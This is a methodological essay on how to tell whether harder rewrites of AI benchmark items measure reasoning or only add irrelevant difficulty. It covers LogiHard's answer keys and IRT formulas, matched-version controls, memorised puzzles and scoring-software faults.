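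The scoring rule accounts for some of the models' difficulty. A typical hardened item has six options, and one misjudged option makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judges each option correctly 83% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right 0.83⁶ = 33% of the time. Models got 31.2% of the items right when one option was correct and 12.4% when two or more were.

The volunteers and the models were tested differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. The volunteers answered a fixed set of 30 items, while the models took an adaptive test, in which a program chooses each item to suit the ability it has estimated so far. Stronger test-takers therefore get harder items, which makes the share of correct answers hard to interpret by itself. The volunteers also worked on both versions of every item, and solving the original gives most of the solution to the hardened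 one. Still, the models' scores fell by 26 to 56 points between original and hardened items, while the volunteers' scores fell by 4.5, and these differences in procedure seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The researchers classified 408 of the models' failures, some into more than one class. In 86 (21%), the model had misjudged one of the original statements. In 367 (90%), it had made a mistake turning its judgments into a set of options, usually by leaving some out. In nine, it had written down the final answer incorrectly. In 58% of all responses to hardened items, the model stopped after finding one or two correct options, even though it had recognised others in its reasoning. By the researchers' account, then, most of the added difficulty comes after the model has solved the original problem.

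### Whether the answer key survives

Liu and colleagues say that LogiHard guarantees "validity-by-construction", meaning that the new answer key follows logically from the old one. A theorem prover confirms this for every item. This is an advantage over asking a language model to rewrite a question, with no guarantee that the answer stays the same. But the prover takes the truth values of the four statements from the old key, so it can't detect a wrong value. Turning an ordinary item into true and false statements can introduce such errors.

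In the promotion example, neither statement II nor its negation follows from the text, because the overseas project might or might not suffer for some other reason. Option D, "not II", is correct only if it means "II is not the right answer to the original question". The general instructions to the models don't explain this convention, and a careful logician could reject the option. Negated options appear in 216 of the 539 items (40%).

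The problem is worse when the original question asked for the best option. In another published item, a scholar notices that ethnic groups who avoid tobacco and alcohol live shorter lives, and infers that smoking and drinking may not affect lifespan. The original question asked which statement most effectively challenges this inference. Statement II is that the abstaining groups also have a monotonous, very high-calorie diet. Statement III is that smoking and drinking are major causes of the two deadliest cancers. The original answer was II, and a solver only had to judge it more effective than III. The hardened item marks III as false, so its correct answers include the option "not III and not IV".

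Claude Opus 4.6 left that option out because III also challenges the argument. Liu and colleagues agree that it does, yet they present the omission as a typical failure to combine judgments. On a plain reading, the model was right and the answer key was wrong. Nobody has counted how many of the 367 failures are like this one, but such cases may not be rare, since the researchers chose this one as an illustration.

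They also claim that a memorised answer no longer helps, because the original option never appears among the new ones, but it does appear in the question, as one of the four statements. A model that has memorised from its training data that III was the right answer to the promotion question can fill in the table above without reasoning about promotions. The claim assumes that the model can't tell how the new options relate to the old ones, but the wording of the new options makes the relation fairly obvious.

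The chances of success multiply here, as in the earlier example of clutter and deduction. GLM-5 got 69.7% of the difficult original items right and 38.3% of the hardened ones. If the two sets are otherwise equally hard, it combined its judgments correctly about 55% of the time (0.697 × 0.55 = 0.38). A copy of GLM-5 that had memorised every original answer would then score about 55% on the hardened items. Memorisation would still raise the score by about 17 points, and the remaining errors would come from mishandling "and", "or" and "not".

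### Difficulty assigned by formula

LogiHard also reports each model's ability on the scale of item response theory, adding a term for guessing to the two-parameter formula:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance that a test-taker with very low ability gets the item right. Test builders normally estimate a, b and c from the answers of many test-takers. Liu and colleagues assign them by rule instead. Discrimination, a, is 0.8 for the simplest kind of hardened item and rises in equal steps to 2.0 for the most complex. The difficulty, b, comes from how the language model Kimi-k2.5 reasoned about the question:

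b = (S − 72)/54 + 0.1(λ − 2) + log₁₀ L − 3.17 + (σ − 100)/200

S is a score for the reasoning's complexity, λ is the number of logical connectives per 100 tokens, L is the reasoning's length in tokens, and σ is its number of segments. If Kimi-k2.5 had written twice as much about a question and the other quantities stayed the same, b would rise by 0.3, even if every model found the question easy. Kimi-k2.5 also wrote the reasoning before the hardening, so b appears to leave out the difficulty that the new options add. A model that fails because of the new options would then get a lower ability estimate, instead of the item getting a higher difficulty estimate.

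The guessing term, c, is wrong for multi-select items. The researchers set it to one divided by the number of options, which is 17% for six options. But six options allow 63 possible sets of one or more, so blind guessing finds the right set less than 2% of the time. Qwen3.6-plus scored 5%, better than blind guessing but far below the formula's 17% minimum. The reported ability drops of 1.05 to 3.14 units are therefore not measurements in the usual sense. The raw percentages are more informative, despite the adaptive choice of items.

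### Whether combining judgments is part of reasoning

Liu and colleagues would disagree that the added work is bookkeeping. They argue that a model that understands logical consequence should be able to use the same knowledge when it is presented in compound statements. Real problems require a solver to combine several conclusions without losing any, and a model that stops after finding one correct option may also overlook a drug's second side effect or another condition in a contract. They estimate that a typical item needs only about 16 simple operations after the solver has judged the statements. Models allowed 65,536 output tokens still failed, while people had little trouble.

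This is a reasonable case if the test is meant to measure logical reasoning in general. "And", "or" and "not" are the elements of propositional logic, and a model makes a real mistake if it recognises an option as true but leaves it out when told to select every correct one. The case is weaker if the test is meant to measure what the original exam questions did, which is whether someone can see what follows from a passage or what weakens an argument. The hardened versions test that no better than the originals. They add a separate task that is the same for every item, and that task alone may cause a low score.

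Haladyna and Downing's rules for writing exams for people already advised against a related format, "complex" multiple choice, in which the options are combinations such as "I and III only". They did so because research on students had found such items harder but no more informative than ordinary ones. Multi-select has more defenders, and some tests of dangerous biological knowledge use it.

The objection is strongest when the subject isn't logic. Liu and colleagues applied their method to 128 MMLU questions in fields that included law, mathematics and medical ethics, and accuracy fell from 89.8% to 42.9%. They see this as a success because it shows that the method works in any field and that the drop doesn't come from missing knowledge. But someone using the hardened questions to measure a model's knowledge of law would conclude that it knows less than half of what it was asked. Liu and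 colleagues also warn against using the format to select people for jobs or university places without further checks, because it could create "artificial cognitive barriers unrelated to the target domain".

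## Comparing matched versions of an item to find why scores fell

A hardened item usually differs from its original in several ways. A LogiHard item, for example, has more text, new options and a stricter scoring rule. To find which change lowered the score, a test builder can write versions of the item that each include only some of the changes, then compare the results. An experiment with medical students shows why this is better than judging by eye.

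### A crossover experiment with medical students

*Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* (Pham, Besanko and colleagues, 2018) describes 100 pairs of multiple-choice questions on medicine and surgery. Both questions in a pair had the same content, but one had a flaw that item-writing guides warn against. There were ten pairs for each of ten flaws.

Answering one question in a pair helps a student answer the other, so the researchers used a crossover design. Paper A had the flawed versions for five of the ten flaws and the sound versions for the other five, and Paper B had the reverse. If one group of students were stronger, the flaws would appear to raise scores in one half of the exam and lower them in the other. At the University of Adelaide, 106 students took Paper A and 157 took Paper B. Transcription errors spoiled two pairs.

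| Flaw | Expected effect on scores | Change in score (points) | Change in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary wording | Lower | +3.9 | −0.03 |
| Correct option is the longest | Higher | +4.4* | +0.05 |
| Two options form an obvious pair | Higher | −3.6 | +0.08 |
| "None/all of the above" as a distractor | Lower | −2.3 | −0.03 |
| Negative phrasing | Lower | +10.4* | −0.07 |
| Question lacks direction | Lower | −2.8 | +0.01 |
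| Main idea is in the options, not the question | Lower | −13.1* | −0.01 |
| Options out of order | None | −1.5 | +0.01 |
| A named medical term gives a clue | Higher | +8.3* | +0.02 |
| Implausible distractors | Higher | +4.5* | −0.05 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference between the two groups' scores. Discrimination here is the correlation between a student's success on an item and their total score.

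Only four of the nine flaws that the researchers expected to matter had the predicted effect. Unnecessary wording did not make the questions harder, and negative phrasing made them easier, perhaps because the one false statement stood out. The reviewer of these questions had more than 25 years' experience writing such items. If experts can't reliably tell which wording will lower scores, a builder probably can't tell why models fail a hardened item by reading it.

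Pham and colleagues also report that no flaw significantly changed an item's difficulty. This seems to contradict the table, because their measure of difficulty is just the share of students who answer correctly. The contradiction comes from the standard errors. In the analysis of difficulty, the standard error is 10.2 points for every flaw with ten pairs and 11.4 for negative phrasing, which had eight pairs left. These are the figures one gets by treating the flawed and sound versions as unrelated questions:

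SE = s √(2/n)

Here n is the number of pairs, and s is how much difficulty varies from question to question, about 23 points. But a question about an obscure disease is hard in both versions, and subtracting one version's score from the other's cancels what they share. If r is the correlation between the two versions' difficulties, the standard error of the average difference is

SE = s √(2(1 − r)/n).

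If r were 0.9, the standard error would fall from 10.2 points to 3.2, and the 13-point drop would be about four standard errors instead of 1.3.

The experiment was too small to show much about discrimination. Most items had a discrimination of about 0.2, and the 95% intervals extend about 0.10 on either side of each estimate, so a flaw could have halved an item's discrimination without the researchers noticing.

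Without matched pairs, it is hard to separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of the question that contains it. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* (Rush, Rankin and White, 2016) examined 1,925 questions from a year of veterinary exams. Questions with implausible distractors were less likely to be both difficult and good at separating stronger students from weaker ones, even after the researchers adjusted for course and instructor. This fits the higher scores in Adelaide, but those questions may have been easier because of their topics, since a teacher may struggle to think of plausible distractors when the topic is easy.

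### Six versions of one item

A language model can answer each version of an item in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the others, so the builder can test all the versions on one model and doesn't need two groups of test takers. Six versions are enough to test for most kinds of irrelevant difficulty.

| Version | Compare with | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | Starting point |
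| Hardened item | Original | Size of the drop to explain |
| Original padded with neutral text of equal length | Original | A lower score points to irrelevant difficulty from length |
| Hardened item with its irrelevant part pointed out | Hardened item | A higher score points to irrelevant difficulty from the added text, or to an answer key that this text made wrong |
| Hardened format with trivial content | A perfect score | Errors point to irrelevant difficulty from the format, or to a faulty key or scorer |
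| Hardened item after practice on the format with unrelated content | Hardened item | A higher score points to irrelevant difficulty from an unfamiliar format |

If these controls leave part of the drop unexplained, three causes remain: the rewritten item requires more of the capability it is meant to measure, the rewrite removed a shortcut, or the answer key is wrong.

The padding should resemble the added text in every way except that it is irrelevant to the question. For the CombiChem contract, it might be clauses about office hours or typefaces, placed where the hardener put its recitals. A repeated notice like the one Lin and colleagues used is probably too easy to ignore.

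Pointing out the irrelevant part takes one sentence, such as "The opening recitals do not affect the answer." Someone has to decide that this sentence is true, which also checks the answer key. Without that check, the result can mislead. In the basketball problem with three reclassified shots, a model told to ignore the added clause would give the old answer and match the old key, so its score would recover even though the key was wrong. The note also does part of the model's task if the test is meant to measure whether the model can pick out the relevant facts by itself.

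In the trivial-content version, the builder keeps the item's format but replaces the subject matter with something no model gets wrong. A LogiHard item could have the statements "a triangle has three sides" and "a triangle has five sides", with options such as "not II" and "neither I nor II". If a model fails this version, the failure isn't one of legal or medical reasoning. If strong models all give the same "wrong" answer, the rule that generates the answer key may be wrong.

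Practice can mean solved examples in the prompt or further training, either way on a subject unrelated to the test. A few examples may not be enough. They did not help Llama3-8B with GSM-NoOp, but training helped a small Llama model with cluttered problems. So even if examples in the prompt don't help, the format may still be why scores fell. The builder should also give the model the original items after practice, as Tam and colleagues did in their "none of the above" experiment, to check that the practice taught the format and not the subject.

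Some kinds of hardening need a different control. For example, when a program changes the values in a template, the matched version should use numbers of the same size as those in the original, since larger numbers explained some of the drop in scores on GSM-Symbolic.

### A worked example

Suppose a builder has turned 400 logic questions into longer, multi-select items and tested one model on all six versions. These scores are invented.

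| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 90% |
| Hardened item | 54% |
| Original with neutral padding | 81% |
| Hardened item, irrelevant part pointed out | 60% |
| Hardened format, trivial content | 80% |
| Hardened item, after practice | 67% |

The drop to explain is 36 points. As in the earlier example of clutter and deduction, assume that the chances of success at each stage multiply. Padding multiplies the score by 0.81/0.90 = 0.90. The format multiplies it by 0.80, if the model would get every trivial question right in the ordinary format. (The trivial items contain no padding, so this doesn't count the cost of length twice.) The factor left for reasoning is then

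0.54 / (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.83.

Dividing the 36 points among the three factors takes some care, because the size of each loss depends on the order. Adding the format to the original costs 18 points (90% to 72%), but removing it from the hardened item gains only 13.5 (54% to 67.5%). Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. Each factor's share of the drop is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of 0.54/0.90:

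- length: ln 0.90 / ln 0.60 = 21%, or about 7 points
- format: ln 0.80 / ln 0.60 = 44%, or about 16 points
- reasoning: ln 0.83 / ln 0.60 = 36%, or about 13 points

The calculation has not yet used two of the scores, so we can test it against them. If pointing out the irrelevant part removes only the loss from length, the score should be 0.54/0.90 = 60%, which matches the observed score. A much higher score would mean that the added text was misleading as well as long. If practice removes the loss from the format, the score should be 67.5%, and the observed score is 67%. Subtracting points instead would put the loss from the format at 20 points, predict 74% after practice, and leave only 7 points for reasoning. With 400 items, a score varies by two or three points through chance, so 67% is fairly good evidence for multiplying rather than subtracting here.

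The 13 points attributed to reasoning are what is left over, so they may have other causes. If one key in six were wrong and the model never matched a wrong key, the score would fall by a sixth, which would account for all 13 points. To rule that out, the builder can ask specialists to answer a random sample of hardened items without seeing the keys. If they find no wrong keys among 60 items, the true share of wrong keys is probably below 5%.

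### Keeping each item's versions together

The builder also has to know whether each difference is larger than chance would produce. For example, a model might get 180 of 200 items right in the original version and 168 in the hardened version, a drop of six points. If the two versions were unrelated sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be 3.4 points, and the drop would not be significant. But because the items are matched, the builder can count how many results changed. If the model switched from right to wrong on 16 items, switched from wrong to right on 4, and got the same result on both versions of the other 180, the standard error of the paired difference is 2.2 points. If hardening had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time.

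No simple formula gives the standard error for shares like those in the worked example, so researchers usually resample instead. A program draws 200 items at random from the 200, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every share. It repeats this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Each time the program draws an item, it must include the model's answers to all six versions. If it drew originals and hardened versions separately, one sample could contain the originals of easy questions and the hardened versions of difficult ones. Differences between questions that are unrelated to hardening would then usually make the interval too wide. The program should also draw items made from the same template or passage as a group, as Długosz and colleagues did with templates for GSM-Symbolic.

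Pairing does not remove selection by luck, so the hardened items also need fresh answers.

### Making the item easier

The six versions can't show whether a hardened item needs more reasoning or whether the rewrite removed a shortcut. To find out, a builder can make the original item easier while keeping its familiar wording. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this with 97 famous puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but proving it takes some ingenuity. The trivial version, or "unpuzzle", has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

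GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the original puzzles and 19.6% of the trivial versions. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models on the trivial versions, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. The trivial versions needed less reasoning but were about as long and in the same format. If their answer keys are right, scores most likely dropped because the models reused the solutions to the famous originals. That would also mean some of the correct answers on the originals came from memory.

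The models' written solutions support this explanation. In 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, OpenAI's o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to that of the famous version. Even when it solved the chameleon puzzle correctly, it worked through the algebra that the original needs, without using the fact that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

Malek and colleagues also moved 64 of the trivial puzzles to a new setting with the same logic, replacing the chameleons with football fans who change teams. Accuracy in percent for five of the nine models in this comparison was as follows.

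| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine did better in the new setting, so they could solve some puzzles that they failed in the familiar wording. But the way the researchers chose the puzzles exaggerates the gaps. The instructions for writing a trivial version were to check that large models still failed it and to try again if they didn't. For the new settings, the researchers kept a puzzle only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Some errors may also be innocent, since a reader who sees a famous puzzle with one number changed might suspect a typo and answer the version they know.

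Some newer models make the same mistake. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, which according to the researchers ran without extended reasoning, got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1% and GPT-5.4 from 91.1% to 43.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%.

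To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model knew a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. But memorisation doesn't always lead to failure. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and only Claude then did badly on the altered ones. Many of the altered riddles also still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick where there is none. People coped with this better than most models did, with a hundred adults getting 80.5% of the altered riddles right and 50.5% of the originals.

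A related test uses science problems in which a standard formula no longer applies. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports mixed results for models running without extended reasoning. On one problem set, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 lost 12 to 32 points when conditions moved outside the formula's range. On another, the two GPT models showed no detectable loss, while DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 13 points. These problems aren't necessarily easier than the originals, so a drop on them is weaker evidence that a model relies on memorised patterns than a drop on an unpuzzle.

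Warning a model can reduce the errors a little. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*. The best model, o3, solved 59.7% of the altered versions. Five small open-weight models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points when told, for example, not to use outside knowledge or assume missing information. But some of the instructions were about answer format, so part of the gain may have come from answers that were easier to mark.

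If a model fails an easier version, a lost shortcut is a plausible reason for some of the drop that the six versions leave unexplained. The builder still can't tell how many of the original successes depended on memory, because a model can remember a puzzle and also be able to solve it.

### When the comparison itself is faulty

All these comparisons depend on software that edits the items, sends them to the model and marks the answers, and a fault in any of these steps can create or hide a difference between versions. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, published the faults they found in their own work. They had tested two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each of five safety benchmarks. They made three kinds of edits, which changed the format, the wording, or something the benchmark is about. They then divided the average change in score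 from the third kind by the larger of the average changes from the other two. A high ratio was supposed to mean that the model responds more to meaning than to presentation.

In one run, the format edits never reached the model for any question in TruthfulQA or in BBQ, a test of social bias, because the program stored the new style of option labels where the scoring software didn't read them. The researchers had checked for this, but in a different part of the software, where the edits seemed to fail only 0.2% and 1.8% of the time. A builder who added padding to items and lost it in this way would conclude that length makes no difference.

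The software also extracted answers unreliably. It found an answer in only 44% of Qwen's free-text responses to TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong. An edit to an item could therefore change the score by changing how the model phrased its answer, even if the model chose the same option.

Sometimes the scoring did not follow the benchmark's own rules. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The software counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so Mistral's score of 99% looked like near-perfect fairness when it meant the opposite. In TruthfulQA, the software listed the correct options first, and Qwen scored 100% in an early run. In ToxiGen, which asks whether statements are toxic, the software looked for the model's answer among the 50 most likely next tokens. When neither answer was there, it used the more common one, and edits to format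 and wording appeared to have no effect at all. The researchers had introduced this last fault while repairing the lost edits.

They also list two errors of analysis. The first is resampling originals and edited items separately. Their evidence that this does harm is thin, because they have no before-and-after comparison on the same case. The second is using a measure that doesn't suit the benchmark. In BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when an edit swaps one social group for another. Qwen's score didn't change after such edits, which gave it a ratio of zero. But it answered only 34% of the three-option questions correctly, so it may have been guessing.

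In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles written by people, leaving out the questions on which a model ran out of time inflates the accuracy of slow models. In a matched comparison, this can hide a drop completely. Suppose a model gets 90% of 200 originals right, runs out of time on 40 of the hardened versions and solves 144 of the other 160. Its score on the hardened versions is still 90% if the builder leaves out the 40, but 72% if the builder counts them as failures.

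Li and colleagues studied ten cases, with two models on each of five benchmarks. Repairing the software changed the verdict in seven of them. They then graded all ten cases against six checks.

| Grade | Cases |
|---|---|
| Edits did not reach the text that the software scored | CrowS-Pairs with both models |
| The ratio does not suit the benchmark | BBQ with Mistral |
| Nobody had validated the scorer | ToxiGen with both models, XSTest with Qwen |
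| Failed a numerical check | BBQ with Qwen, XSTest with Mistral |
| Exploratory | TruthfulQA with both models |
| Confirmatory | None |

No case could have reached the confirmatory grade, because that required passing all six checks, two of which the researchers had proposed but not implemented. The empty row is therefore not evidence against the five benchmarks. The failed check for Mistral on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, is more informative. Its ratio of 85 was the highest of all, mainly because the ratio divides by the score change from format and wording edits, which was only about 0.01.

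Even the two exploratory cases look doubtful. The TruthfulQA edits were supposed to reverse the question, and they changed the score by an average of 1.000, the largest change possible. Since Qwen answered 48.5% of the original items correctly and Mistral 52.0%, every right answer must have become wrong and every wrong answer right, which is unlikely with a real model. The answer key was probably reversed while the model kept choosing the same option, either because the edit didn't affect its choice or because the edited text was never in its input.

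Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of every fault and its effect on the results. A builder can also catch many faults early by saving the exact text the model receives for each version and scoring made-up answer sheets. A sheet with every answer correct should score 100% on all six versions, and one that always picks the first option should score no better than chance. If a sheet that gives the same answers before and after every edit gets a high ratio, the ratio doesn't measure whether a model responds to meaning.

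## Reading the pattern of answers across models, people and other tests

The comparisons so far need only one model. Once many models have answered both the original and the hardened items, a builder can also check which models' scores fell the most and whether the scores still agree with other evidence of what the models can do.

### Whether weak or strong models lose more

The formulas for item response used so far let a sufficiently able model succeed every time. The four-parameter model drops that assumption:

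P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty, a is discrimination and c is the chance of success for a very weak test-taker. The new parameter, d, is the highest chance of success any test-taker can reach. If d is 0.75, even a perfect reasoner fails a quarter of the time.

Suppose an item has a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 and d = 1, and hardening either raises b to 1 or lowers d to 0.75.

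| | Weak model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original item | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| b raised to 1 | 26.9% (23 points lower) | 88.1% (7 points lower) |
| d lowered to 0.75 | 37.5% (12.5 points lower) | 71.4% (24 points lower) |

When difficulty (b) rises, the weak model loses about three times as much accuracy as the strong one, as expected from a harder item. When the upper limit on accuracy (d) falls, the strong model loses about twice as much as the weak one, as if every model sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to ability. Ambiguous phrasing, an awkward answer format or wrong answer keys could cause this. If a quarter of the hardened items have a key that no model matches, the average d over all the items is 0.75.

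A rise in b doesn't show that the added difficulty is relevant to the capability being tested. If every model reads cluttered text correctly 70% of the time, clutter lowers d to 0.7. But stronger reasoners are often better readers too, and in that case clutter lowers the weak models' scores more, which looks just like a rise in b. Large losses among strong models are therefore a reason to suspect the items, but small losses don't show that the items still measure the intended capability.

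Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted this formula to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They call d "feasibility" and attribute its low values in TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, two sets of science questions, to flawed or vague questions. But they had only 12 models, so they estimated four parameters for each item from twelve right-or-wrong answers. They got similar estimates when they refitted the formula to random subsets of the items. Every refit used the same 12 models, so this check doesn't show what estimates other models would have produced.

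Some of those items may have been too hard. In the fitted results, b rarely exceeds 1, while the best models have abilities well above 3. If a and d are both 1, such models should get even an item with b = 1 right at least 88% of the time, so the formula can account for most of their failures only with a low d. Gemini 2.5 Pro has since scored 84% on GPQA, so most of those questions evidently have answers that a model can find. To tell a high b from a low d, a builder needs some models strong enough to solve the item.

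### Models that differ only on the hardened items

All of this assumes that a single ability determines success. Differential item functioning, a difference in success on an item between groups of equal ability, is evidence against that assumption. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) tests for it in a student exam with a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G.

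G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If β₂ is clearly different from zero, the item favours one group after the regression accounts for ability.

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of untouched items right, but score 70% and 35% on the hardened ones. The left side of the regression is in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so the two hardened scores become 0.85 and −0.62, a gap of 1.47. Logits are better than percentage points because a given difference in ability produces a smaller difference in points near 0% or 100%. If the hardened items required only the ability that the untouched ones measure, the two models should have lost about the same amount. The gap suggests that the hardened items also require a second skill, which one model has more of.

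The second skill may still belong in the test. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) searched 42,180 items from state school tests of English and mathematics for words associated with differential item functioning. Many of these words came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. On a hardened test of deduction, the second skill might be keeping track of a long argument or coping with boilerplate. The builder can give both models the neutrally padded and trivial-content versions from the matched comparison. If the model that scored 35% also does much worse than the other on those, the second skill is probably reading tolerance or care with the format.

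Another explanation for such a gap is that the models were never equally able. Suppose their abilities are 4 and 5.5, and the original items have a difficulty of 0. With a = 1, the models will score about 98.2% and 99.6%. On 200 items that is a difference of three items, which could easily be chance. Now suppose hardening adds only deduction and raises the difficulty to 4. The expected scores become 50% and 82%. The gap is now 32 points, even though the hardened items require no second skill. The original test was too easy to show the difference in ability.

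This problem is especially serious for hardened tests because builders mostly harden tests that models have nearly mastered. The ceiling can also be below 100%. If a fifth of the original answer keys are wrong, a model that solves every item scores about 80%, and two models with that score could differ greatly in ability. The remedy is to match the models on other, unaltered items that measure the same construct and are hard enough that neither model is close to the ceiling.

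Even careful rewording can change the difficulty of some items more than others. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translations of the same items. Like a good hardening rewrite, a translation should preserve the answers. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, 48% of the tested items showed significant differential functioning relative to English, with an average shift of 1.14 logits. On MMLU, the figures were 32% and 1.50 logits. Both averages ignore the direction of the shift, so random errors inflate them, but the share of significant items is far above the few percent expected by chance. Reporting only how much harder a rewrite makes a test overall can therefore miss large differences between items.

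### Predicting difficulty from an item's features

In *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguishes construct representation from nomothetic span. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that test-takers use to solve the items. Researchers study it by changing features of the items and measuring how performance changes. Nomothetic span concerns how scores relate to other measures, such as other tests.

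A test's scores can correlate with other tests as expected even if the test doesn't measure the intended capability. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, give the example of a quantitative reasoning test that people solve mainly by using information from the distractors (the wrong answer options). Its scores might still correlate with other reasoning tests, because able people are also good at using distractors, but the test wouldn't measure reasoning in the intended sense. Similarly, scores on a cluttered test of deduction could still correlate with other tests even if the items mostly measure tolerance for clutter.

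To study construct representation, researchers can try to predict difficulty from the features of an item:

b = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + ...

Each q is a feature, such as the number of deductions or irrelevant paragraphs, and each w is the difficulty that one unit of that feature adds. If the irrelevant paragraphs explain most of the rise in b after hardening, the hardener has mostly added clutter.

Embretson did this for matrix puzzles, in which a person works out the missing figure in a grid. Two features of the reasoning (the number of rules and how abstract they are) and three of the drawing (whether shapes overlap, merge or look distorted) together explained about 80% of the variation in difficulty in a well-known intelligence test. The reasoning features mattered most. She then used 90 new puzzles to fit a formula for discrimination as well. Each additional rule raised difficulty (b) by 0.72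 and hardly changed discrimination (a). Overlapping shapes had no significant effect on b but lowered a by 0.50. The formula gives a discrimination of 1.24 for a puzzle with four concrete rules and no other complications, and 0.74 for the same puzzle with overlapping shapes.

In these puzzles, visual complications made items worse at separating strong reasoners from weak ones, but extra reasoning did not. Low discrimination could also reveal irrelevant difficulty in hardened items, but only if most of the test is free of it, because discrimination measures how closely results on an item track results on the rest of the test. If every item contains the same kind of clutter, the total score reflects tolerance for clutter, and the cluttered items may discriminate very well.

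Features also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In existing matrix tests, how the shapes were displayed was correlated with the number of rules, so Embretson recommends building new puzzles that combine every display with every number of rules. An automatic hardener that adds three paragraphs whenever it adds a deduction creates the same problem, so the builder also needs items with only the extra paragraphs and items with only the extra deduction.

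Language models can now propose the features. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (October 2026), Cui, Debelak and colleagues estimated the difficulty of items in three benchmarks from the answers of thousands of models. They gave groups and pairs of easy and hard items to Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked it to explain the difference. They then selected the explanations that best predicted the difficulty of other items. One explanation selected for GSM8K was that intermediate results feed into later calculations, and items with this property were about 1.5 logits harder.

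The researchers tested whether such properties cause difficulty by having a language model edit questions to add or remove them. In one problem, Mishka buys shorts, pants and shoes. The edit adds shirts, a fourth kind of clothing to keep track of, which changes the answer from $243 to $288. In another, Bernie has four dogs to walk, and the edit removes one. Groups of 16 or 17 small models then answered both versions of each question.

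| Edit | GSM8K, % correct | Logic puzzles, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to make the item harder | 45.0 → 29.8 | 60.6 → 36.8 |
| Meant to make the item easier | 25.6 → 57.8 | 36.8 → 65.3 |

On GSM8K, accuracy moved in the expected direction for 71% of the edits meant to make items harder and 92% of those meant to make them easier. On the logic puzzles, the figures were 78% and 85%. Because edits in both directions worked, the effect can't just be that models do worse on any edited text. This is much better evidence about causes than a correlation between features and difficulty.

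But a cause of difficulty can be a fault in the item. Among the leading explanations for GSM8K, the one with the largest effect was an error in the reference answer. Only 1% of items had such an error, and they were 3.7 logits harder than the rest. Someone still has to decide which causes belong to the construct. An edit also often changes several things at once, since adding shirts adds words and another multiplication. On new items, the explanations predicted only 58% of the variation in difficulty for the logic puzzles, 37% for GSM8K and 9% for Winogrande, a test of common sense. All the models in the editing experiment had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the same edits might hardly affect a frontier model.

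### Items that disagree with the rest of the test

If one ability explains success on a test, models that get an item right should also tend to do better on the other items. An item that weak models solve and strong models fail may be faulty. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to look for faulty items. They showed that under the Rasch model, success on any two items should be positively correlated. For each of nine benchmarks, they computed every item's average correlation with the others and gave the 50 most anomalous items to reviewers, most of them specialists.

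On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had clear faults. The researchers also inspected the first 100 items of GSM8K and found about 30 with faults, nearly all in the scoring. At that rate, 50 random GSM8K items would contain about 15 faulty ones. In one problem, someone buys popsicles and ice cream bars for a total of $7. The scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices in dollars and cents. Such faults can matter a great deal when most models score near the ceiling. After an earlier team removed faulty GSM8K items, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second-highest.

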